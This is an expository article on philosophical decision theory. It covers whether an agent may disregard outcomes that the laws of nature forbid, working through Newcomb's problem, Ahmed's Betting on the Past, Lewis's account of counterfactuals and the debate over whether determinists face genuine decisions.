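# When May an Agent Treat an Outcome as Unreachable? Nomological Possibility in Decision-Making

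## Decision tables, laws of nature and predictors

An event is nomologically possible if it is compatible with the actual laws of nature. A spaceship travelling faster than light, for example, is nomologically impossible. In decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will result, the agent lists the possible outcomes of each option and gives each outcome some weight. Sometimes the agent knows that a listed outcome could happen only if a law of nature failed. Philosophers disagree about whether such an outcome should still count, and those who would exclude it disagree about how. Much of the current argument goes back to puzzles that the philosopher Arif Ahmed published in 2013 and 2014.

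### Options, states and outcomes

Decision theorists usually set out a choice as a table. Each row is an option, something the agent could choose to do as far as it can tell while deliberating. Each column is a state, a way the world might be that the choice does not influence. Each cell is an outcome, the result of taking that option in that state. Every outcome has a utility, a number that reflects the agent's preferences. The agent also has credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 to 1. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities in its row, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

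A decision table's columns are easy to get wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student wondering whether to study for an exam. Suppose passing adds 10 to the student's utility and studying subtracts 1.

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 9 | −1 |
| Does not study | 10 | 0 |

Studying has the lower number in each column, so the student concludes that it is wasted effort whatever happens. This reasoning ignores the fact that studying raises the chance of passing. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explicitly requires the states in an adequate table to be independent of the acts. "Passes" and "fails" don't meet this requirement, because the student's choice influences which of them comes true.

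One solution is to keep the table but let the probabilities vary from row to row. If the student has credence 0.8 in passing given study and 0.3 in passing without it, studying is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7, and not studying is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. Another is to redraw the columns as states that the choice does not affect, and write the student's credence in each state at the top of its column.

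| | Would pass either way (0.3) | Would pass only by studying (0.5) | Would fail either way (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 9 | 9 | −1 |
| Does not study | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The sums are again 7 and 3. Studying is evidence of passing because it causes passing, so the two repairs give the same result here. They can give different results when an option is evidence for something it does not cause.

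### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case of that kind, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, and the opaque box holds the million if the forecast was one-boxing and nothing if it was two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and knows that nothing it does now will change the forecast.

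Nozick's agent thinks the forecast is "almost certainly" correct. Later writers often give a number. In Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, the agent is 99% confident in the forecast whichever option it considers. Let each dollar be worth one unit of utility.

| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

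Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an option's value is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probability given that the agent chooses it. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, and taking both is strong evidence that it is not. So the values are:

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

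The gap is very large, but one-boxing would have the higher evidential value even with a much less accurate predictor. If the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, its accuracy only has to exceed 50.05%.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an option's value depends on what it would bring about, holding fixed whatever lies outside the agent's influence. The contents of the opaque box lie outside it. Write *c* for the agent's credence that the million is there. That credence is now the same in both rows:

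- one box: 1,000,000*c*
- both boxes: 1,001,000*c* + 1,000(1 − *c*) = 1,000,000*c* + 1,000

Two-boxing is ahead by exactly 1,000 whatever the value of *c*, whether the agent is nearly sure that the box is full or nearly sure that it is empty.

The dominance argument underlies this arithmetic. The million is either there or not, the agent cannot affect which, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in each case, so the agent should take both. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, states the argument's exact conditions in terms of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. The agent must be certain that it has no influence over whether the million is present. Among worlds with the million, it must prefer every world where it takes both boxes to every world where it takes one, and the same must hold among worlds without the million. Nobody defends the exam student's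 similar reasoning because it fails the condition about influence.

Kment reports a companion argument that some people find more persuasive. If the agent could see into the opaque box, it would want both boxes whatever it saw. If the agent knows what it would choose with better information, it seems odd to choose differently because it lacks that information.

Defenders of one-boxing mainly point out that people who take one box tend to leave rich, while those who take both tend to leave with $1,000. Causal decision theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrational choosers, and that each rich one-boxer could have left with $1,000 more by taking both boxes. In a letter to the philosopher David Lewis, later published as Stalnaker (1980), Robert Stalnaker put the reply in terms of regret. If the two-boxer had taken one box, it would have been rational to bet that the million was there, but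 acting otherwise would have altered "only the fair betting odds, not the facts". Neither side has conceded, though some theorists think one-boxing is clearly right if the predictor is infallible, meaning that the agent is certain the prediction is correct.

### Dependency hypotheses

CDT needs columns that the choice does not influence, and for the exam it took some care to find them. Lewis offered a general recipe in *Causal decision theory* (1981). Let each column be a dependency hypothesis: a full statement of how the things the agent cares about depend, and do not depend, on what it chooses. The redrawn exam columns were simple examples. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, follow Lewis in treating a dependency hypothesis as a set of counterfactuals, which are conditionals about what would happen if something were the case. There is one counterfactual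 for each option. Newcomb's problem has two such sets:

- *K*₁: if the agent took one box it would get nothing; if it took both it would get $1,000.
- *K*₂: if the agent took one box it would get $1,000,000; if it took both it would get $1,001,000.

Lewis's formula for the value of an option *A* is then

*U*(*A*) = Σᵢ *C*(*K*ᵢ) × *u*(*A*, *K*ᵢ)

where *C*(*K*ᵢ) is the agent's credence in a dependency hypothesis and *u*(*A*, *K*ᵢ) is the utility of the outcome that *A* would have if that hypothesis were true. In words: go along the row, multiply each outcome's utility by the credence in its column, and add. With *c* as the credence in *K*₂, this reproduces the causal sums above.

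This formula weights both cells in a column by the same credence, since the choice does not influence which dependency hypothesis is true. In the evidential sum, by contrast, the cells in the left-hand column of Newcomb's table had weights of 0.99 and 0.01. An agent following Lewis's formula as it stands can give one cell no weight only by having no credence in the whole column.

The formula needs adjusting when outcomes are chancy. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, imagines a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. There may be no fact about how the coin would land if the agent took the bet. If so, the agent has zero credence in both "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100", so every term in the sum is zero and a terrible bet looks as good as declining it. Lewis avoided this by including in the dependency hypotheses what the chances of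 each result would be. The utility in the formula is then an average over those chances. Most cases in the debate about laws involve no chance, so the simple version is enough for them.

According to Elga, under both EDT and CDT the agent supposes that it takes an option and then averages over what might follow, but the two theories use different kinds of supposition. An evidential decision theorist asks what is probable given that the agent takes one box, while a causal decision theorist who follows Lewis asks what would happen if it did. Lewis's theory therefore needs an account of which counterfactuals are true, and the laws of nature play a large part in any such account.

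### Laws, determinism and kinds of possibility

A law of nature is a physical law, not a legal rule, which people make and can break. Lewis remarks in *Philosophical Papers Volume II* that few would deny that laws are at least regularities without exceptions. But not every such regularity is a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* compares the generalisation that all uranium spheres are less than a mile across with the same generalisation about gold spheres. Quantum theory and the nature of uranium plausibly entail the first, while the second just happens to be true because nobody has made so large a ball of gold. On Lewis's theory, laws are the regularities that belong to the true description of the world with the best balance of simplicity and strength. Other philosophers think that laws govern events and make them happen, and a few doubt that there are any exceptionless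 laws. These disputes matter less here than a point most parties share, that a supposed law is not a law if anything ever happens contrary to it.

Determinism is the view that the laws of nature and the state of the world at any one time together logically entail everything else that happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains that in many physical theories, the laws and the present state entail the past as well as the future. Determinism does not make the future predictable, because a deterministic system can be so sensitive to small differences that no one inside the world could calculate what it will do. An agent can therefore be certain of determinism and have no idea which option it will take. Whether determinism is true of the actual world is an open question.

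The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists ten senses of "cannot", including those in which nothing can travel faster than light, you cannot deduct a holiday from your taxes, and Fred cannot be the killer. A law of nature rules out faster-than-light travel, a legal rule prohibits the deduction, and the evidence excludes Fred. Nomological possibility concerns only what the laws of nature allow or rule out.

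Nomological possibility is narrower than logical possibility. On the usual definitions, given by Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner, a proposition is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic, and physically possible (their term for nomologically possible) if it is consistent with the laws of nature. A ship moving at twice the speed of light involves no contradiction, but it would violate the laws of physics.

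Nomological possibility also differs from epistemic possibility, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* describes as what may be true given what someone knows. An outcome can be possible in either sense without being possible in the other. For an engineer in 1850, it was epistemically possible that some machine would one day outrun light, although the laws of nature excluded it. No law of nature stopped Fred from committing the murder, but a detective who has checked his alibi can rule him out. Credences follow epistemic possibility, so an agent that does not know that an outcome would break a law has no reason yet to treat it as unreachable.

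Under determinism, an option can be compatible with the laws of nature but impossible in combination with a particular past. Raising an arm and leaving it down are both compatible with the laws. But if yesterday's state of the world, together with the laws, entails that the arm stays down, then raising it after that past is incompatible with the laws. If that past defines one of the columns of the decision table, the impossible combination is a single cell. An agent who believes in determinism will usually suppose that some cells in its table are impossible in this way, without being able to tell which.

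### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose that determinism is true and that an agent leaves its arm down at noon. The state of the world a minute before noon, together with the laws, entails that the arm stays down. So if the agent had raised its arm, either the earlier state would have been different or something would have happened contrary to the actual laws.

Jonathan Bennett points out in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* that two worlds with the same deterministic laws can differ at noon only if they differ at every earlier time. Keeping the laws therefore has a major drawback, since a lawful world in which the arm goes up must differ from the actual world throughout its past.

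Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, took the other course. On his account, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in those worlds where its antecedent holds that are most similar to the actual world. Similarity is a trade-off between matching the actual past and obeying the actual laws. The most similar worlds where the arm goes up match ours exactly until noon or slightly before. Then a small "miracle" occurs. For example, a few extra neurons fire that would not have fired under the actual laws. The arm rises, and from then on everything follows the actual laws. The miracle breaks our laws but not those of the world it occurs in, since a regularity with an exception in that world is not one of its laws.

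This fits how people usually think about what they might have done. Someone who wonders what would have happened if they had caught the earlier train does not imagine that the distant past was different too. Kment cites Jeremy Goodman and Cian Dorr for the opposite view, on which the nearest worlds keep the actual laws perfectly and differ from ours throughout the past, though perhaps only by tiny amounts. Holguín and Teitel (2024), in *On the Plurality of Counterfactuals*, argue that the debate between the two camps rests on ignoring how much the meaning of a counterfactual shifts with context. If they are right, the question "what would happen if I did this?" may not have a single answer for a decision theorist to use in a formula.

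On Lewis's account, the contents of the box in Newcomb's problem are the same whichever option the agent considers, as causal decision theorists want. The predictor filled the box or left it empty yesterday, and the nearest worlds for both options share that past. If determinism is true, one of the options may well require a miracle, but the miracle only allows the agent to choose differently and doesn't affect the payoff. In a bet on the past, the payoff can depend on the miracle, because it depends on whether an earlier state of the world and the laws together settle what the agent will do.

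## How to spot a calculation that counts outcomes the laws forbid

Ahmed's Betting on the Past is a bet of this kind. It appears in his *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* (2014), the preprint of which is titled *Causal Decision Theory is false*. An agent who is certain that determinism is true must accept one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past and the actual laws of nature determine that the agent takes Bet 2. The payoffs are in dollars, each worth one unit of utility.

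| | P | Not P |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 10 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | 1 | −10 |

If the agent takes Bet 1, the past and the laws determined that it would, so P is false and the agent loses $1. If it takes Bet 2, P is true and it wins $1. The agent can work this out before choosing. It will never collect the $10 prize or pay the $10 penalty, because either outcome would violate the laws.

CDT still puts Bet 1 ahead. The distant past is outside the agent's influence, so the credence in P, written *p*, is the same in both rows:

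- Bet 1: 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1
- Bet 2: *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10

Bet 1 is worth 9 more than Bet 2 at every value of *p*. With *p* at 0.9, Bet 1 is worth 8.9 and Bet 2 is worth −0.1. With *p* at 0.01, they are worth −0.89 and −9.89. An agent that has decided to take Bet 1, and so expects to lose $1, will still calculate that Bet 2 would have cost it $10. Under EDT, Bet 1 is worth −1 and Bet 2 is worth 1.

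Each half of the causal comparison relies on an outcome that the laws forbid. If P is true, Bet 1 pays 10 and Bet 2 pays 1, but the laws of nature rule out taking Bet 1. If P is false, Bet 1 loses 1 and Bet 2 loses 10, but the laws rule out taking Bet 2.

### The wording of P

The causal calculation works only if the agent has no influence over P, so Ahmed words P carefully. The agent accepts Bet 1 by raising its hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is true if the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the laws of the actual world, entails that the agent now lowers its hand. P is about the hand and not the bets, so it does not refer to itself.

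Ahmed also stipulates that "the actual world" still means our world when the agent considers what would happen in another one. Whether P is true in another world then depends only on what that world was like on the chosen date. Suppose our laws entail that the hand goes down if a certain electron was in a certain state that day. P is then true in every world where the electron was in that state, including one where a miracle sends the hand up and one where the agent doesn't exist.

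On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the nearest worlds for both options share their past, so the facts about the electron are the same in each, and so is the truth value of P. The agent doesn't know whether P is true, but it knows that P would have the same truth value whichever bet it took. Ahmed uses a version of CDT from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, which weights each result by the agent's credence that the result would come about if it took the option. He argues that any theory worth calling causal would also favor Bet 1 here, since Bet 1 is better in both columns and the agent has no influence over which column is actual.

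### Ahmed's two premises

Ahmed keeps apart two claims that a critic might answer in quite different ways. His descriptive premise is that CDT favours Bet 1. His normative premise is that the agent ought to take Bet 2. (He also needs CDT to apply to the agent at all, and he secures this by assuming that an agent can choose freely although the past and the laws determine its choice.)

The normative premise rests mainly on intuition. Everyone Ahmed asked, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred Bet 2, including the causal decision theorists, who insisted that their theory must agree. The poll was informal, and at least one person has disagreed in print. Ahmed adds that a bookmaker could take $1 from anyone who chooses Bet 1 every time they play. He also redraws the table with columns for whether the laws of nature hold until a few minutes after the choice. Bet 1 then pays −1 if they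 hold and 10 if they fail, so it looks like a $1 bet, at ten to one, on something the agent is certain will not happen. A causal decision theorist could object that these columns are not proper states, because on Lewis's account whether a law would fail depends on which option the agent takes. Ahmed offers the redrawn table only to make the intuition vivid.

The simplest of several objections to the descriptive premise is that the table is misleading and should contain only the two lawful results, −1 for Bet 1 and 1 for Bet 2. Ahmed replies that causal decision theorists aren't entitled to remove the other results. Before choosing, the agent has some credence in P. Because its choice makes no difference to P, it must have the same credence that P would be true if it took Bet 1, and that credence is the weight on the $10 prize. Sandgren and Williamson disagree, and their repair of causal decision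 theory begins by excluding outcomes the laws forbid.

Other objectors argue that the agent can influence the past. On the agency theory of causation, causes are by nature means for agents to control things. The correlation between the agent's choice and P would still hold if the agent chose freely, so on this theory the choice influences P and CDT favours Bet 2. Ahmed answers that every human action would then be a cause of each of the causes that determined it, however ancient. He doubts that a theory with this result is about causation, but he grants that someone who accepts the theory may take his argument to show that, if CDT is true, everything we do influences the distant past.

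The published article also discusses how somebody would find out whether P is true before paying. The obvious method is to watch the agent's hand, but then the payoff depends on the hand and not on the past. Since the agent controls its hand, CDT favours Bet 2 after all. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws* (2021), thinks this matters a good deal for how people react to the story. Ahmed avoids the problem by removing the bookmaker and letting the agent simply care whether P is true. In that version, the agent strongly wants the past to have been the kind that leads it to lower its hand, and mildly enjoys raising its hand.

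Another objection is that the betting case teaches us nothing new, because Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor has the same structure. Ahmed replies that many thoughtful people take both boxes even when the predictor is infallible, whereas he found nobody who preferred Bet 1. He adds that many sensible people believe in determinism, but only a very credulous agent would believe in an infallible predictor.

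Finally, a causal decision theorist might say that an agent whose choice is determined by the past isn't free, so CDT need not cover its choice. Ahmed replies with a case in which the laws are merely probabilistic. Let Q be a past state that holds 80% of the time when the agent takes option 2 and 20% of the time when it takes option 1. Option 1 pays 3 if Q holds and −1 if not, and option 2 pays 1 if Q holds and −3 if not. CDT favours option 1 because it pays 2 more whether or not Q holds, although agents who take option 1 lose 0.2 on average and those who take option 2 gain 0.2. This reply is weaker than the original case because none of the outcomes is impossible. That makes it much like Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 80% of the time, where causal decision theorists have always been willing to take both boxes.

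### Simone's car

In Betting on the Past, the agent's credence in P has no effect on the causal ranking. Sandgren and Williamson describe a case where a high credence distorts the ranking. Simone is convinced of determinism and has credence 0.99 in H, a proposition about the past. If she accepts a bet on H, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false. She also knows that H, together with the laws, entails that she won't bet.

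| | H (0.99) | Not H (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 10,000 | −10 |
| Refuses | 0 | 0 |

Simone can't influence H, so under CDT the expected value of accepting is 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9,899.90, compared with 0 for refusing. But the laws rule out a world in which she bets and H is true, so if she bets, H is false and she loses $10. Sandgren and Williamson call it wishful to bet in the hope of the car, because she could win it only if the laws were different.

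Simone's calculation is also unstable. As she becomes more inclined to bet, she gains evidence that H is false, and the value of betting falls, reaching zero when her credence in H is 1 in 1,001. To account for this, one version of CDT has her deliberate until she is indifferent between accepting and refusing, and another has her leave the choice partly to chance. Sandgren and Williamson reply that neither is good enough, since she shouldn't regard accepting as permissible at all.

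Impossible losses can mislead an agent just as impossible prizes can. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* begins with a bet that an agent can accept or decline. The bet pays $1 if the past and the laws determine that the agent accepts, and costs $1 otherwise. An agent certain of determinism can therefore be sure of winning $1 by accepting. Yet if the agent starts with credence 0.3 that it will accept, the causal value of accepting is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so it turns down the bet to avoid a loss that the laws rule out.

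### Outcomes without a utility

In *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), Schwarz traces these puzzles to a point of logic. The agent influences neither the past nor the laws, so a careful agent would like to hold both fixed while comparing its options. Under determinism it can't, because the past and the laws together leave only one option.

Toby Solomon's *Decision: Impossible* (2018) turns this into a problem for CDT that doesn't rely on intuitions about bets. It redraws the Betting on the Past table for an agent that is unsure whether its choice is predetermined, and leaves the impossible outcomes blank.

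| | Past and laws determine Bet 2 | Past and laws determine Bet 1 | Nothing determines the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | | −1 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | 1 | | −10 |

The agent has some credence in every column and can't influence which one is true, so CDT gives the blank in the left-hand column the same positive weight as the 1 below it. The blank stands for taking Bet 1 in a world whose past and laws entail taking Bet 2. There is no such world, so the agent has nothing to like or dislike. Schwarz had already asked how anyone could assign a value to an outcome that contains a contradiction. A sum is undefined if one of its terms has a positive weight but no utility, so CDT yields no value for Bet 1 or, by the same reasoning, for Bet 2.

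Pruss (2010) had similarly observed, in *Causal Decision Theory and Determinism*, that an agent in a deterministic world is trying to estimate two values, one of which is undefined. Solomon's version applies even to an agent who doesn't believe in determinism, as long as the agent has some credence, however small, that something has already determined this particular choice.

It matters that the agent can't influence what determines the choice. Suppose instead that nothing has determined it, and someone adds a column headed "the agent will take Bet 2". By taking Bet 1, the agent would make that heading false. The contradictory combination of Bet 1 with that column therefore has a causal probability of zero, so the calculation doesn't need a utility for it.

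In one of the three solutions Solomon considers, the agent could always assume that nothing has determined its present choice, which removes the columns containing the blanks. Solomon favoured this in 2018 as a precise form of the old idea that we must act as if we were free. However, the agent may have to assume something that its evidence counts against, or even something it is nearly certain is false. This solution also doesn't vindicate Ahmed's intuition, because Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 loses $10 in the remaining column, so Bet 1 is still better.

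Alternatively, the agent could give each blank a weight of zero and move that weight to other outcomes in the same row. The weights would then differ between rows, even though the agent influences none of the columns. The case for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem depended on those weights being equal. Suppose an agent is certain that something has determined its choice, and is 99% confident in the forecast whichever choice that is. If it drops the impossible combinations and scales up the remaining weights in proportion, the row for one box contains only states that determine one-boxing, and the million is there in 99% of them by weight. The row for both boxes contains only states that determine two-boxing, and the million is there in 1% of them by weight. The values are 990,000 and 11,000, the same as under EDT. More complicated ways of moving the weight can preserve two-boxing in this example,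 but they need some justification besides the agent's lack of influence.

The agent could also fill in the blanks by asking what it would get if it took Bet 1 even though the past and the laws determined that it would take Bet 2. On Lewis's account, a miracle would occur, P would remain true, and the agent would collect $10. This restores Ahmed's original table and the preference for Bet 1. Solomon asks why an agent should care what it would get in a world it is certain is not actual.

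### The case for taking Bet 1

Some philosophers accept the descriptive premise and reject the normative one. Weirich (2015), reviewing Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, gives the standard defence. Taking Bet 1 is evidence that P is false and that the agent will lose a dollar, but given that P is false, the agent would have lost more with Bet 2. Causal decision theorists reason the same way about an infallible predictor.

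Elga thinks causal decision theorists are under some pressure to agree. According to McNamara, Elga points out that Betting on the Past meets the conditions of the dominance argument as fully as Newcomb's problem does. Anyone who finds the argument decisive in Newcomb's problem therefore needs a reason to abandon it in Betting on the Past. McNamara believes there is one, and cites Kment's remark that Bet 1 seems self-undermining, rather like a bet that you won't accept that very bet.

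Schwarz doesn't share Ahmed's intuition about the past. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws* he considers the version without a bookmaker, in which the agent wants P to be true and also likes raising its hand. P then resembles a prediction that the hand will go down. It would be good news if P were true, but the agent can't control that. It can control whether it gets the enjoyment of raising its hand, so raising it looks like the better choice to Schwarz. But he says that he has no strong intuitions about the case, and is tempted to conclude that there is no fact about what the agent should do.

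Schwarz is more confident that Ahmed's wording encourages the opposite reaction. "The laws of the actual world" can mean the laws of whichever world turns out to be actual, or the laws of this particular world. Readers naturally take it the first way, on which the agent can make P false by raising its hand, and CDT also recommends Bet 2. Only the second meaning, which Ahmed stipulates, puts P beyond the agent's influence. Schwarz would prefer to replace P with an explicit list of possible states of the ancient world. The ambiguity is a good reason to be wary of quick verdicts on the story. But an agent that is certain of determinism and takes Bet 1 is certain to lose $1 on either meaning, because P has the same truth value in the actual world on both.

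In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow gives a causalist explanation of why intuitions about some similar cases are mistaken. An agent chooses between two boxes with identical contents. Both hold $100 if a predictor foresaw that the agent would take the left box, and $10 if the predictor foresaw the right. The agent is certain the prediction is accurate. Taking the left box feels better, but Gallow thinks this is an illusion, because the agent controls what it will have reason to believe about the money and mistakes this for control over the money itself. Imagining a friend who can see inside the boxes corrects the mistake, since whatever the friend sees, there is no reason to prefer either box.

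A causal decision theorist could try the same remedy on Betting on the Past. A friend who knew whether P was true would see that Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2. But the friend would also know which bet the agent would take, because P states what the past and the laws determine. Pruss argues that, under determinism, it no longer makes sense to ask which choice would be better news to a friend who knows everything causally upstream of the choice. The $9 difference always includes a payoff that the friend knows the agent won't receive.

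Sandgren and Williamson call philosophers who think Simone should bet "die-hard causalists". They concede that if the die-hards are right, CDT is already compatible with determinism. But they ask the die-hards to explain why Simone's bet isn't wishful, when she could win only if the laws were broken. The usual defence shows what would happen if Simone bet and H were true, which nobody denies, but it doesn't explain why that should count in favour of betting.

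### Checking the columns

Whichever side is right, you can easily check a calculation for outcomes the laws forbid by looking at each state in the table. If a state and the laws together settle which option the agent takes, every other option in that state's column leads to a forbidden outcome.

| Decision | State | Option it settles | Forbidden outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | Would pass only by studying | None | None |
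| Newcomb's problem, 99% forecast | Forecast: one-boxing | None | None |
| Simone | H | Refusing | Winning the car |
| Betting on the Past | P | Bet 2 | Winning $10 with Bet 1 |
| Betting on the Past | Not P | Bet 1 | Losing $10 with Bet 2 |

The last row assumes, as Ahmed does, that the agent is certain of determinism. If the choice might be undetermined, "not P" no longer settles what the agent chooses, and the laws allow the agent to lose $10.

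A table can pass the test even if the agent believes in determinism. An agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella can use the columns "rain" and "no rain", because neither settles what it will do. If a column settles the option only because the choice influences whether the column is true, the table needs redrawing, as the exam student's did. "The agent will take Bet 2" is such a column when nothing has already determined the choice.

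When a column fails, the agent can check how much the forbidden outcome contributes to the result. Simone's 9,899.90 is the sum of 9,900 from winning the car, which the laws forbid, and −0.10 from losing $10, the only outcome they allow if she bets.

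## Whether there is still a choice when the laws settle it

Some causal decision theorists think CDT doesn't need to be changed, because an agent has no decision to make if the past and the laws already settle what it will do. On this view, CDT gives no advice in Betting on the Past, so it can't give bad advice there. Sandgren and Williamson call this the No Decision response. If it is right, an agent in such a case doesn't need a method for excluding outcomes.

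Jordan Howard Sobel gave an early version of this argument in *Infallible predictors* (1988). He was writing about a predictor who cannot be wrong, but Sandgren and Williamson point out that the same reasoning applies to determinism. An agent faces a decision only if it thinks at least two actions are open to it. An agent that believes the past has already fixed its action must think that only one is open, though it can't tell which until it is sure what it will do. Such an agent, in Sobel's words, "cannot consistently so much as even think that both actions are open", so it faces no decision and there is no fact about what it ought to do.

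Sobel's argument applies to every choice, not only to bets. Someone who believes in determinism thinks the past and the laws leave only one possibility even when they order lunch, so on this argument they never face a decision. Ahmed adds in *Causal Decision Theory is false* that any evidence for determinism would also be evidence that CDT doesn't apply to creatures like us. He replies that decision theory should cover the decisions people actually face, whether or not those decisions are free in the strictest sense. If CDT can't do that, he prefers a theory that can, such as EDT.

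### Deliberating while believing in determinism

Sobel's argument depends on what it means to think that an action is open. Kapitan observes in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* that, to deliberate, people must assume they could either perform or refrain from each act they are considering, though they may be wrong. Peter van Inwagen has made a similar claim. If "could" means that the past and the laws allow each act, a determinist who deliberates has inconsistent beliefs. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can rationally deliberate while believing in determinism. Caruso (2020) argues against them in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*.

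Caruso begins with his own choice of what to wear one morning. He considered the weather and whom he might see, while believing that causes beyond his control determined what he would pick. He is more certain that he deliberated while holding this belief than of any philosophical argument to the contrary. An opponent can grant that he deliberated and still deny that he did so rationally, so Caruso also needs to explain how his beliefs were consistent.

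He explains this by arguing that deliberation requires only epistemic openness, which he spells out using a condition from Derk Pereboom. For each option, the agent must be uncertain whether it will take that option, and must not believe that doing so conflicts with anything it treats as settled. A determinist choosing a shirt meets this condition because they don't know enough about the past and the laws to work out which shirt they will choose.

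An example of van Inwagen's shows that an option's being epistemically open isn't sufficient for deliberating about it. A man in a room with two doors believes that one of them is locked and impassable, but has no idea which. Both doors are epistemically open to him, and he can deliberate about which handle to try, but it seems he can't deliberate about which door to leave by. A determinist might appear to be in this man's position all the time, with every door but one locked.

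Pereboom therefore adds a second condition. The agent must believe that if it judged an option best, it would normally take that option as a result. The man in the room doesn't believe this, since he might judge the left-hand door best and find it locked. The determinist can believe that if they judge the blue shirt best they will put it on, even though earlier causes determined that judgment.

An agent in Betting on the Past can meet both conditions. Before it chooses, it doesn't know whether P is true, and it expects to raise its hand if it judges Bet 1 best and to lower it if it judges Bet 2 best. So if "open" has the epistemic sense, the inconsistency Sobel describes doesn't arise. Sobel's defenders can insist on the stronger sense, but then they have to say that it is irrational for a determinist to think about what to wear, which is hard to believe.

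### Being able to do what the laws rule out

A compatibilist, who thinks that determinism is consistent with free choice, can go further and say that the agent is able to take either option. Lewis defended this view in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), replying to van Inwagen. Suppose the past and the laws determined that Lewis would put his hand down on his desk. Since he can't change the past, it seems he was able to raise his hand only if he was able to break a law of nature, which nobody can do.

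Lewis replied that the argument confuses two abilities. The first is the ability to break a law, which means doing something that either is a law-breaking event or causes one, such as throwing a stone faster than light. He agreed that he lacked this ability. But he accepted that he had the second, the ability to do something such that, if he had done it, a law would have been broken. On his account of counterfactuals, the law-breaking event, or miracle, would have occurred shortly before he raised his hand. Raising his hand would not have been the miracle, because people raise their hands all the time without violating any law of nature, and it would not have caused the miracle, because the miracle would have come first.

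Some people will find even the weaker ability hard to accept. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, offers them an alternative account of counterfactuals, on which a different choice, even under determinism, would have involved neither a violation of the laws nor different initial conditions for the universe.

Even if Lewis is right and the agent in Betting on the Past is able to take either bet, it doesn't follow that the $10 prize should count in favour of Bet 1. Sandgren and Williamson accept that Simone is able to bet on H, although H and the laws determine that she won't. They add that being able to act in a way that would involve a violation of the laws doesn't make it rational to act for the sake of one. Lewis's distinction gives them some support, because the agent could win the $10 only if there were a miracle, and on his account the agent wouldn't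 bring about the miracle.

### Joyce's version

James Joyce defended the No Decision response more carefully in a 2016 review of Ahmed's book. As Sandgren and Williamson present it, his version depends on how the agent describes the possible states. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to take an umbrella and splits the "rain" column of their decision table into "rain, and the laws determine that I take the umbrella" and "rain, and the laws determine that I leave it", then does the same with "no rain". Each column now allows only one act, so the agent can only wonder which column is actual. Joyce says that someone deliberating with a table like this "is engaging in an epistemic exercise, not an agential one".

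A determinist deciding whether to carry an umbrella can go back to the simpler columns of the decision table, so determinists still make ordinary decisions. Betting on the Past has no simpler columns, because its payoffs depend on P. Joyce can therefore deny that Betting on the Past is a decision without denying that determinists make ordinary ones.

Sandgren and Williamson ask why it should matter what the agent cares about. Someone who leaves the umbrella at home can't excuse themselves by saying that the universe settled what they would do and they merely found out. It's hard to see why having a bet on P should make that excuse acceptable. The bet gives them no new knowledge of what they will do, and they have just as much control over their hands.

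Elga describes a more general argument for the No Decision response. A situation might count as a genuine decision only if some set of columns correctly represents what the agent does and doesn't influence. Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 in a deterministic theory D. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent now raises its hand. The agent influences neither D nor H, so each should keep the same probability whichever act the agent supposes.

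But if the agent supposes that it raises its hand, H is true in every world where D holds, so H must have a probability of at least 0.9. If it supposes that it doesn't, H is false in every such world, so H can have a probability of at most 0.1. No probability for H meets both conditions, and the same conflict arises whenever the credence in D is above one half. One could conclude that the agent isn't facing a genuine decision. Elga notes that one could instead accept that the decision is genuine and give up theories that evaluate every option by supposing that the agent takes it. He adds that Joyce makes a more nuanced claim, that the case isn't a genuine *Newcomb problem*. That would block the dominance argument for Bet 1 but leave open whether the agent has anything to decide.

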